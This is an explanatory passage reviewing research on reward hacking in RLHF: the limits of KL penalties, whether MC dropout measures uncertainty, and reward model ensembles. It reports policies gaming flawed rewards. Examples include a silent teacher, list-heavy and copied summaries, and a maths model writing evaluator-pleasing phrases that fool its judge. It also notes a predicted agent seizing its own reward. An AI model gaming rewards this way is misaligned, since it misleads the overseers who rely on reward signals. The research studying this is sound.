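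Suppose a reference policy gives a good answer 10% of the time, an ordinary one 89.9% of the time and a flawed one 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the other two. The reward model scores the good and ordinary answers correctly but gives the flawed one a 2. Its average error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.002, so it would appear very accurate in a standard test.

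| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Good answers | Flawed answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 0.08 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.48 | 44% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| β = 0.2 | 4.17 | 39% | 58% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| β = 0.1 | 6.86 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.005 |

A single error on one rare answer is enough to make true reward rise and then collapse while proxy reward keeps rising, the same pattern as in the experiments. The collapse is complete at a KL divergence of 6.86 nats, less than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed when they trained GPT-2 to write in a positive style.

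Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that, for bounded rewards, the difference in true reward between the two policies is at most a constant multiplied by the typical size of the errors on the reference policy's responses and by the spread of the true reward. This is close to what practitioners assumed, but the constant can be very large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, its upper limit is about 7 when β = 1 and almost 5 billion when β = 0.1. These are worst cases, and real training runs usually stop short of the best penalised policy. Still, the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong compared with the range of the rewards.

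### When the reference policy is an imitation

Staying near the reference policy is reassuring only if the reference policy is safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy near the reference can still do things people would never do. Developers may hope otherwise because language models learn largely by imitating text that people wrote.

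Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a 1% probability because it hasn't seen enough examples to rule it out. The KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the model's is about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks very good. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people's behaviour, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

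The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analysed an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to those that take less code to write. One explanation of human behaviour is that people act as they always have until some new event occurs, then do whatever maximises the reward. Data from before the event can't rule this out. If adding this switch to the explanation takes 100 extra bits of code, a policy that starts maximising reward after the event has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 69 nats over its whole lifetime. More training data barely helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

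Nobody can build this predictor, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher talking to a student, and earned reward when another network judged the student's replies to be positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. With a KL limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

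Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because Mixtral predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts above the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher this silent, which suggests that the policy was more than 10 nats from human behaviour. They advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token, because a brief divergence can change the rest of the conversation.

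The experiment confirmed that a policy can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't learned to rule out. The resulting failure, a silent teacher, is mild, and the experiment didn't test the theory's more worrying prediction that an agent would take control of its own reward.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible explanations of what people do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the correct explanation is among those considered, a policy near this imitator must also be near the people it imitates. But no one yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might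 be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic.

Their paper also gives a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, a common alternative that adds up the differences in probability without taking logarithms. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximise the flawed reward become more probable, even if the reference policy is perfect. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

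### Measuring states instead of actions

A policy can also choose actions much like the reference policy's and still end up in very different situations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan describe a simulated system that controls insulin for people with diabetes. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

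Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the policy visits each state. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the average of P/Q over the policy's choices, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy often chooses something the reference policy rarely does. Suppose a policy always gives one response. If the reference policy gives that response once in a million times instead of once in a thousand, the KL divergence doubles, but the chi-squared divergence rises from 999 to 999,999. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where moving a little probability onto errors above one million gave a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats, the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

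They proved a lower limit on the gain in true reward, which depends on the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards under the starting policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r.

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound is negative, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. They also proved that almost no constraint on changes in actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

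The table shows the true reward in four of their tests, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher numbers are better, and the units differ between rows.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
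| Insulin control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented a collapse in all four tasks, but it gave almost no improvement over the starting policy in the pandemic task and none in insulin control. Penalising states and penalising actions gave similar results for the chatbot because a chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states to reach, which makes the two penalties equivalent. The choice between them should matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but there developers have to train another network to estimate the divergence in states, and its estimates can also be wrong.

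In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) arrived at chi-squared divergence while studying a different problem, learning from a fixed set of comparisons. They argue that KL divergence is a poor measure of how uncertain a reward model is about responses that rarely appear in the data. Methods that rely on it may need data that covers every policy they might choose, including bad ones. With a chi-squared penalty, the amount of data needed depends only on how well the comparisons cover the good policy developers hope to match.

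Their method changes one line of DPO, adding the ratio P/Q to its logarithm. The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, and Huang and colleagues prove that it can't extend to preferences in general. The practical advantage may also be small. When Xu and colleagues reimplemented the method to summarize Reddit posts, its summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for ordinary DPO and 40.2% for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

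### Correcting the reward model

Another response is to correct the reward and let the policy move freely. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage but leaves the flawed reward unchanged.

Xu and colleagues trained a pessimistic reward model, which gives a response a low score unless the human comparisons support a higher one. They started with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly used it to pick the best of 64 responses. They then adjusted it to score the picked responses lower relative to the reference policy's usual responses, while still requiring it to predict people's choices. Responses that had been picked because of the reward model's errors lost their advantage, since no human choices supported their high scores.

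| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the pessimistic reward model, removing the penalty improved the policy. Its best win rate was practically the same as the ordinary method's, so on this task the advantage was that it didn't need the penalty. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and the ordinary one 91.8%. A high KL divergence is evidently not a fault in itself, since a policy 114 nats from its reference can be good. The experiments used small models, only two tasks, and a judge model instead of people.

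*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. Reward models tended to be more accurate for such policies, and the method did better than a KL penalty in several experiments with language models. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the theoretical link between this insensitivity and reward model accuracy relies on extra assumptions, including continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses between discrete tokens.

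### An advantage that nobody had claimed

Some theorists found gaps in the KL penalty's protection, while others found that the penalty makes learning more efficient. An algorithm that learns from feedback usually has to correct its current estimates, either by adding a bonus to uncertain options so that it explores them or by subtracting a margin so that it avoids them. Zhu and colleagues showed that without such a correction, a fitted reward can lead to a bad choice no matter how many comparisons there are.

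Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a KL penalty makes these corrections unnecessary. The algorithm can fit a reward model, compute the best penalised policy for it, collect more comparisons and repeat. The policy's total shortfall from the best penalised policy over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, whereas without a penalty the total shortfall must grow at least as fast as √T in the worst case. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by ten but log T by only 1.5. If the dataset is fixed in advance, halving the permitted shortfall requires about twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. Zhao and colleagues had proved similar rates from 2024 onwards, but mostly for algorithms that included the corrections.

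The penalty keeps every candidate policy within a fixed ratio of the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a response at most exp(1/β) times more or less common than it is under the reference policy. Sampling from the reference policy therefore produces evidence about every response that the final policy might favour.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, found that learning is even faster when the goal is only to identify the best response to each prompt. The total shortfall then stays below a fixed limit, however long learning continues. The proof assumes a clear gap between the best response and the next best.

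Huang and colleagues found that KL methods use data inefficiently, which seems to conflict with these results because the two groups compare the policy with different targets. Wu and colleagues measure its shortfall from the best penalised policy at a fixed β, whereas Huang and colleagues compare it with a good policy defined without the penalty. Matching that policy may require a small β, and the constant in the bound by Wu and colleagues grows like exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

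The efficiency results also assume that one of the candidate reward models is correct, so errors come only from limited data and shrink as more is collected. They give no guarantee when labelers consistently miss a fault, and the penalty then helps the policy learn the wrong reward faster.

### The verdict on the penalty

Limiting KL divergence limits harm under narrower conditions than practitioners first assumed. It does so when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, or when rewards are bounded and the penalty's weight β is large compared with their range. In either case, the reference policy must also be safe. Practitioners stated none of these conditions as the penalty spread, and independence probably fails in ordinary RLHF. The penalty still works well for chatbots because developers can try several values of β and have people judge the results.

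Developers can no longer treat a small KL divergence as evidence that a policy has no serious faults. The divergence is an average, so it can stay tiny while a few responses change completely. For agents, it can also fail to reflect the cumulative effect of many small changes in behaviour.

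## Does dropout measure what a network does not know?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but it can't identify which of a reward model's scores are wrong. To do that, developers would need a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data would reduce. A 2015 theory suggested that many networks already contained such a measure because developers had trained them with dropout.

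### A remedy for overfitting

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Each time the network processes a training example, the software switches off each hidden unit with probability 0.5. A unit can't rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes, so it has to learn something useful on its own. On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropping hidden units reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

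In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues explained the method as a way to average many networks with little computation. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ "thinned" networks, one for each choice of which units to keep, all sharing the same weights. Prediction uses every unit, with each unit's outgoing weights multiplied by the probability that the unit was kept during training. This approximates the average of all the thinned networks in a single pass.

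Hinton and colleagues compared dropout with Bayesian averaging, which gives more weight to networks that the data make more probable. Dropout is much simpler and weights all the thinned networks equally. They aimed to improve predictions, and the single pass through the full network at test time discards information about how much the thinned networks disagree.

### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that this disagreement measures the network's uncertainty. Their argument has four steps.

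1. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training data turn a prior distribution into a posterior. Where data are scarce, networks drawn from the posterior make different predictions, and the spread of these predictions is the epistemic uncertainty.
2. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani therefore used variational inference, looking for the smallest KL divergence from the posterior within the family of distributions that dropout produces. In this family there is one set of weights, and chance decides which units to switch off.
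3. Minimising that divergence is equivalent to minimising the average prediction error plus a second KL divergence, between the chosen distribution and the prior. Switching off units at random for each training example gives an unbiased estimate of the error. The second divergence is approximately a penalty on large weights, which engineers often add anyway. Ordinary dropout training therefore already minimises the required sum.
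4. To sample from the approximate posterior, leave dropout on and run the same input through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction. Their variance, plus a constant for noise in the data, is the uncertainty.

This method, called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, needs no retraining, and in one test ten passes through the network gave a reasonable estimate. On ten standard datasets, MC dropout assigned higher probability to held-out data than two specialised Bayesian methods did. That measure also rewards accurate predictions, so the result is only partly evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

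Gal and Ghahramani also trained networks on measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and used them to predict later values. Far from the data, an ordinary dropout network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With MC dropout, the average prediction was equally wrong, but the individual predictions were widely spread. When the network used another common type of unit, the spread stopped growing with distance from the data.

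### Uncertainty that does not shrink

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer restated the objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A network with a single weight θ illustrates it.

Suppose the network has to estimate the average of some measurements, and that average is 1. Dropout removes the network's only weight, θ, 10% of the time, so the network predicts θ in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest. Training can't change the zeros, so it minimises the squared error by setting θ to 1. The predictions then have an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, whether there were ten measurements or ten million.

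If the prediction is divided equally among 100 weights instead of one, the standard deviation falls from a third of the average prediction to a thirtieth. The relative spread in this example depends on the size of the network and the dropout rate, not on the amount of data. Osband and colleagues proved that, for any network with a fixed dropout rate, copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the spread unchanged. They call this result "somewhat contrived", but training a network on a thousand independent repetitions of the same findings should reduce its uncertainty.

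This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines that pay out 50% and 60% of the time by estimating each payout with a one-weight dropout network and playing the machine with the higher estimate. About 10% of the time, dropout sets the better machine's estimate to zero, and the agent usually plays the worse one. It keeps making this mistake at the same rate forever. Gal and Ghahramani had seen something similar in a small reinforcement learning test. An agent using dropout learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still making random moves.

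Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replied in *Concrete Dropout* that the dropout rate should be learned along with the weights, not fixed. With a fixed rate, a network can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which makes it fit the data badly. In a test on a network with three layers of 1,024 units, the spread fell as the data grew from 10 to 10,000 points. The learned rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4.

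*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate goes to zero as data accumulate, so the spread vanishes. We can apply its formula to the one-weight example, assuming measurement noise of 1 and a normal prior for θ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Measurements | Correct uncertainty | Dropout fixed at 10% | Tuned dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
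| 10 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00000000002 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | Practically 0 |

The fixed rate is nearly right for ten measurements by coincidence. Tuning the rate makes the spread shrink as data is added, but much too fast. Removing the only weight causes a large error on every measurement, so the best rate falls exponentially with the amount of data. The correct uncertainty falls only with the square root of that amount. Large networks are less extreme because each unit matters less, as the learned rates in *Concrete Dropout* suggest. But tuning doesn't guarantee a spread of the right size, and Gal acknowledges in his chapter that tuning "can give mixed results".

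### Is the approximation Bayesian?

The one-weight example also shows why critics question the Bayesian interpretation. A true posterior for θ covers a continuous range of values, whereas dropout allows only θ and 0. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) uses a model with ten weights, for which dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. None of these was the function that generated the data, so MC dropout gave the true model a probability of zero. The MC dropout distribution had an infinite KL divergence from the exact posterior, while approximations based on normal distributions had divergences between about 0.8 and 4.2.

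A probability of zero is less serious than it sounds, because any finite collection of networks will almost certainly miss the exact truth, and predictions close to the truth may be good enough. A more serious problem is that all 1,024 functions come from removing weights from a single set, so their spread mostly reflects how dropout works. If the data support two very different explanations, one set of weights generally can't represent both.

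Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that MC dropout changes the Bayesian model. It adds a prior belief that each weight may be zero, with a probability the user chooses, and never updates that belief. Learning the dropout rate partly addresses this, but the method is still restricted to one set of weights.

Ghahramani, who co-wrote the original MC dropout paper, also worked on repairing the theory. In *Variational Bayesian dropout: pitfalls and fixes*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) proposed replacing the KL divergence with a measure called quasi-KL, because the usual formula breaks down when the approximation allows only isolated values. They showed that earlier justifications for dropout lead to quasi-KL as a limit. Dropout training therefore still has a mathematical interpretation, but not quite the one that made MC dropout popular.

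### Gaps in the data

A network's uncertainty should be greater where it has seen no data. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that MC dropout can't always achieve this. They considered networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and rises linearly for positive ones. If dropout isn't applied to the network's inputs, the variance of the predictions anywhere between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

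This follows because the variance is a weighted sum of the squared outputs of the hidden units. Each squared output is a convex function of the input, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so the variance is convex too. If the network is certain on both sides of a gap, it must also be certain inside it, whatever its dropout rate. The spread can still grow beyond the outermost data points, so the good result on carbon dioxide doesn't contradict the proof.

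Networks with two or more hidden layers can in principle produce any pattern of variance. But when Foong and colleagues trained deeper networks with MC dropout, they were often about ten times too confident between clusters of data. Some training runs started from weights that already gave wide uncertainty between the clusters, but training removed that uncertainty.

They then tested how this affects active learning, where an algorithm asks for labels on the examples it is most uncertain about. Each method chose 50 examples from data on ship engines. With one hidden layer, MC dropout had an error of 0.69 when it chose its own examples and 0.22 when they were chosen at random. It had missed some clusters of data while repeatedly sampling others. Exact Bayesian inference in a very wide network had an error of 0.04 with its own choices and 0.12 with random ones. With three hidden layers, MC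 dropout did about 10% better than random choice.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, made a more direct comparison by training three kinds of model on a wavy curve with no data in the middle: a Gaussian process (a statistical method that puts a probability distribution directly on functions), a Bayesian neural network with weights sampled from its posterior, and a network with MC dropout. The first two became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread of the MC dropout predictions stayed nearly constant everywhere, whether the network was trained on 15, 50 or 150 data points. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors inside a circle with no training data but was no less certain there.

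The networks in these experiments were small and used a fixed dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues say that more tests are needed before anyone rejects the method completely. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests adjusting the dropout rate on held-out data to correct uncertainty that is too low overall. Recalibration probably wouldn't help much, though, because if the spread is the same everywhere, increasing it doesn't show a user where the gap is.

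### Why doctors and engineers still use it

Despite these problems, Le Folgoc and colleagues describe MC dropout as a mainstream method in medical imaging. Many uses need much less than a correct posterior. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, study "supervisors", programs that block a network's prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A supervisor might pass a difficult scan to a doctor. Supervisors work as long as higher uncertainty goes with a higher chance of error, and the size of the spread doesn't matter.

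In 2017 Christian Leibig and colleagues tested such referrals for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. When they referred the cases that MC dropout marked as uncertain, diagnoses on the remaining images became more accurate. A hospital can check whether this holds for its own patients, but the check is less reassuring for unfamiliar cases, such as images from a new scanner, where a constant spread of predictions would give no warning.

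### Ensembles without a Bayesian argument

Djupskås and colleagues found that simply combining dropout networks trained from different random starting weights restored uncertainty in the gap. Combining networks without dropout came even closer to the Bayesian methods, so the separate training runs mattered more than the dropout.

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. They trained several networks, often five, on the same data from different starting weights. Each network gave probabilities or a range for its answer, and the ensemble averaged them. The researchers justified the method by its experimental results and did not claim that the networks were samples from a posterior.

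In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods, including MC dropout, on data that differed increasingly from the training data, such as blurred or noisy images. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the difference grew. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks were usually enough. But training five networks takes five times as much computing as training the single network that MC dropout uses.

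Bayesian explanations came later. In 2020, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging better than many methods presented as Bayesian, because separate training runs find quite different solutions that fit the data. MC dropout explores only variations on one solution. But ordinary training does not ensure that an ensemble contains solutions in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires.

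In an example of what can go wrong, Osband and colleagues had trained an ensemble on eleven points, ten with the value 0 and one with the value 5. The networks fitted the points exactly and agreed almost everywhere else, including far from the data. An agent that has never received a reward can have the same problem, because all its networks may predict zero reward for places it has never visited.

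Their remedy adds a different fixed random network to each member of the ensemble, and training adjusts the member so that the sum of the two fits the data. Members then agree near the data and tend to disagree elsewhere. For linear models with normally distributed noise, this method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if each member also trains on a slightly different noisy copy of the data. In the same year as Wilson and Izmailov's paper, Bobby He, Lakshminarayanan and Yee Whye Teh proved that adding a suitable random function to each member makes an ensemble of extremely wide neural networks sample from a posterior, which ordinary ensembles of such networks don't do.

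Researchers have more recently questioned what ensembles add when each network is already very large. Taiga Abe and colleagues found in 2022 that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and its uncertainty estimates on shifted data. Niclas Dern, John Cunningham and Geoff Pleiss later explained part of this with a simplified model, in which the hidden units are random and training adjusts only the output weights. If each network has more than enough units to fit its data, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. Disagreement between members therefore measures how much predictions would change with a larger network, not with more data. Language models also learn their hidden units, so the proof doesn't settle what disagreement between them means.

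### What language models use instead

MC dropout was standard in parts of machine learning, but never in alignment. Gal and colleagues mentioned AI safety as a possible use in 2017, yet the InstructGPT recipe trains the policy on a single reward score with no estimate of uncertainty. Alignment researchers who wanted such an estimate have mostly used ensembles of reward models. Many large language models also train without dropout, because most of their training text is used only once or a few times and overfitting is less of a concern. Switching on dropout damages such a model because it never learned to work with missing units, and the Bayesian argument doesn't apply to it.

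Researchers working with current language models use signals that are easier to obtain. They look at the probabilities the model gives its own words, ask it to state its confidence, train small classifiers on its internal activations, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal developed a version of this last method called semantic entropy. It groups answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and then measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. With ten answers, the entropy is zero if all of them agree, and 1.03 nats if five give one date, three give another and two give a third.

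Semantic entropy helps detect answers that a model makes up differently each time. It can't detect a false belief that the model repeats consistently, and Farquhar and colleagues did not claim that it could. It can also be high when the model isn't missing any knowledge, for example when the model is asked to name a French city, because many answers are correct.

Preference training can change these signals without changing what a model knows. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 gave probabilities that closely matched how often it was right on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training weakened this match. This may be partly because raters prefer confident answers. The formula for the best penalised policy implies that training would then make those answers more probable, so the model would appear more certain without having learned any new facts about the question.

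### The verdict on disagreement

The fixed-rate version of MC dropout, which became common after 2015, does not measure what a network does not know. The spread of its predictions can stay the same whether data accumulate or are absent, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty has to distinguish these two situations. MC dropout can still rank familiar cases by difficulty, if users check the ranking on cases like those they will meet.

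In a deep ensemble, disagreement between the separately trained networks is a useful warning, but agreement is good evidence of knowledge only if the networks would have disagreed without the relevant data. They can also agree because they share a starting model, training data or a mistake in the labels.

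## Do ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking?

Preference learning used ensembles from the start. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons collected so far, and trained the policy on their average score. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of video clips people would compare. They drew ten times as many pairs as they would show, had each reward model predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

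To test whether choosing pairs by disagreement helped, the team repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, using labels generated from the true reward. Choosing by disagreement worsened results on some tasks, and the team called it "a crude approximation" to the uncertainty they wanted. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, later counted a benefit in about three quarters of the team's tasks.

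Researchers then hoped to use disagreement between reward models to restrain the policy as well. Separately trained reward models should give similar scores to responses like those people have compared, and different scores to unfamiliar ones, where each model is extrapolating. If developers lower the reward wherever the models disagree, training discourages the policy from producing those responses. This would be more selective than a KL penalty, which discourages good departures from the reference policy along with bad ones.

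### Does disagreement track error?

Gleave and Irving tested the premise on language models. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on only 4,096 of the 92,858 human comparisons of summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. To select each one, the software drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement in the ensemble did no better than choosing at random, and neither did two other selection methods.

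The selection method could have been at fault, so they also tested directly whether disagreement tracked error. They trained one reward model on all the human labels, then used its predictions as the true labels for an ensemble's data. This let them calculate the ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error.

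The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that summaries it gave a 70% chance of winning did win about 70% of the time. But a prediction near 50% can mean either that people are split or that the reward model lacks data. The ensemble was supposed to distinguish these cases but mostly failed.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar. Each started as a copy of the same pretrained language model. This greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but it meant that the members differed only in a randomly initialised final layer and in the resampling of their data. The study covered only summaries. Active selection might also have done better if the software could have generated new pairs instead of choosing from existing ones.

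### Large gains with synthetic labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had much more success. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, took the place of people. In some tests the researchers flipped 25% of its labels at random, because human labelers disagree about that often. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways:

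- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a constant times the variance of the scores.

Suppose four of an ensemble's five reward models score a flawed response 1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it 6, while all five score a better response 1.8. Ranking by average score puts the flawed response first, by 2 to 1.8. Ranking by lowest score puts the better one first, by 1.8 to 1, and so does subtracting half the variance from the average, which reduces the flawed response's score to 0 and leaves the better one at 1.8.

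When the team picked the best of 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the plain average when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required β = 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

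The variance penalty also worked as intended. With noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models rose about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their plain average, but only about 20% when the reward included the penalty.

These conditions suited ensembles. Random flips have no pattern, so they are unlikely to lead all five members to the same mistake. Human labelers often err in consistent ways, as when Ziegler and colleagues' labelers favoured copied sentences. The gold model also both produced the labels and judged the results, so the original labels reflected every quality that counted in the final judgment.

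### Human labels and shared mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the suspicion about pretraining in *Helping or Herding?*, using reward models trained on human comparisons. The Google team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

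Taking the lowest or middle score in an ensemble can mislead, because only the differences between a Bradley–Terry model's scores matter. The lowest of five scores might come from a member whose scores all happen to be lower. The team avoided this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's choices.

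In one test, each reward model or ensemble picked the best from a set of summaries, and a judge compared that summary with one from the original policy. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining won 90%. Separate pretraining more than doubled the ensemble's gain over a single reward model, but pretraining several language models instead of one is expensive.

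During reinforcement learning, outputs were scored by a larger reward model, and these scores sometimes fell as training continued. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. The larger model was trained on the same human data as the reward models being tested, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second evaluation, using a language model not trained on those data, detected more reward hacking. No people rated the outputs, so it is somewhat uncertain how much the summaries improved.

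Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the trained policies' writing that every member had rewarded:

- A helpful assistant began to write about half its answers as lists. In the human data, only about 8% of responses were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the source.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid.

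Even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. In the human comparisons of Reddit summaries, for example, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and all the reward models extended that pattern to lengths far beyond any that people had compared. So an ensemble can be confidently wrong far outside its training data, even if it is uncertain about close calls within it.

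### A panel of different models

Ensemble members might share fewer mistakes if they came from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learning school mathematics. The reward depended on the probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?" When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

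The researchers next averaged the judgments of four evaluators: the model being trained and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model learned empty patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted. The evaluators were general language models answering a question, not reward models trained on human choices, and the training had no KL penalty.

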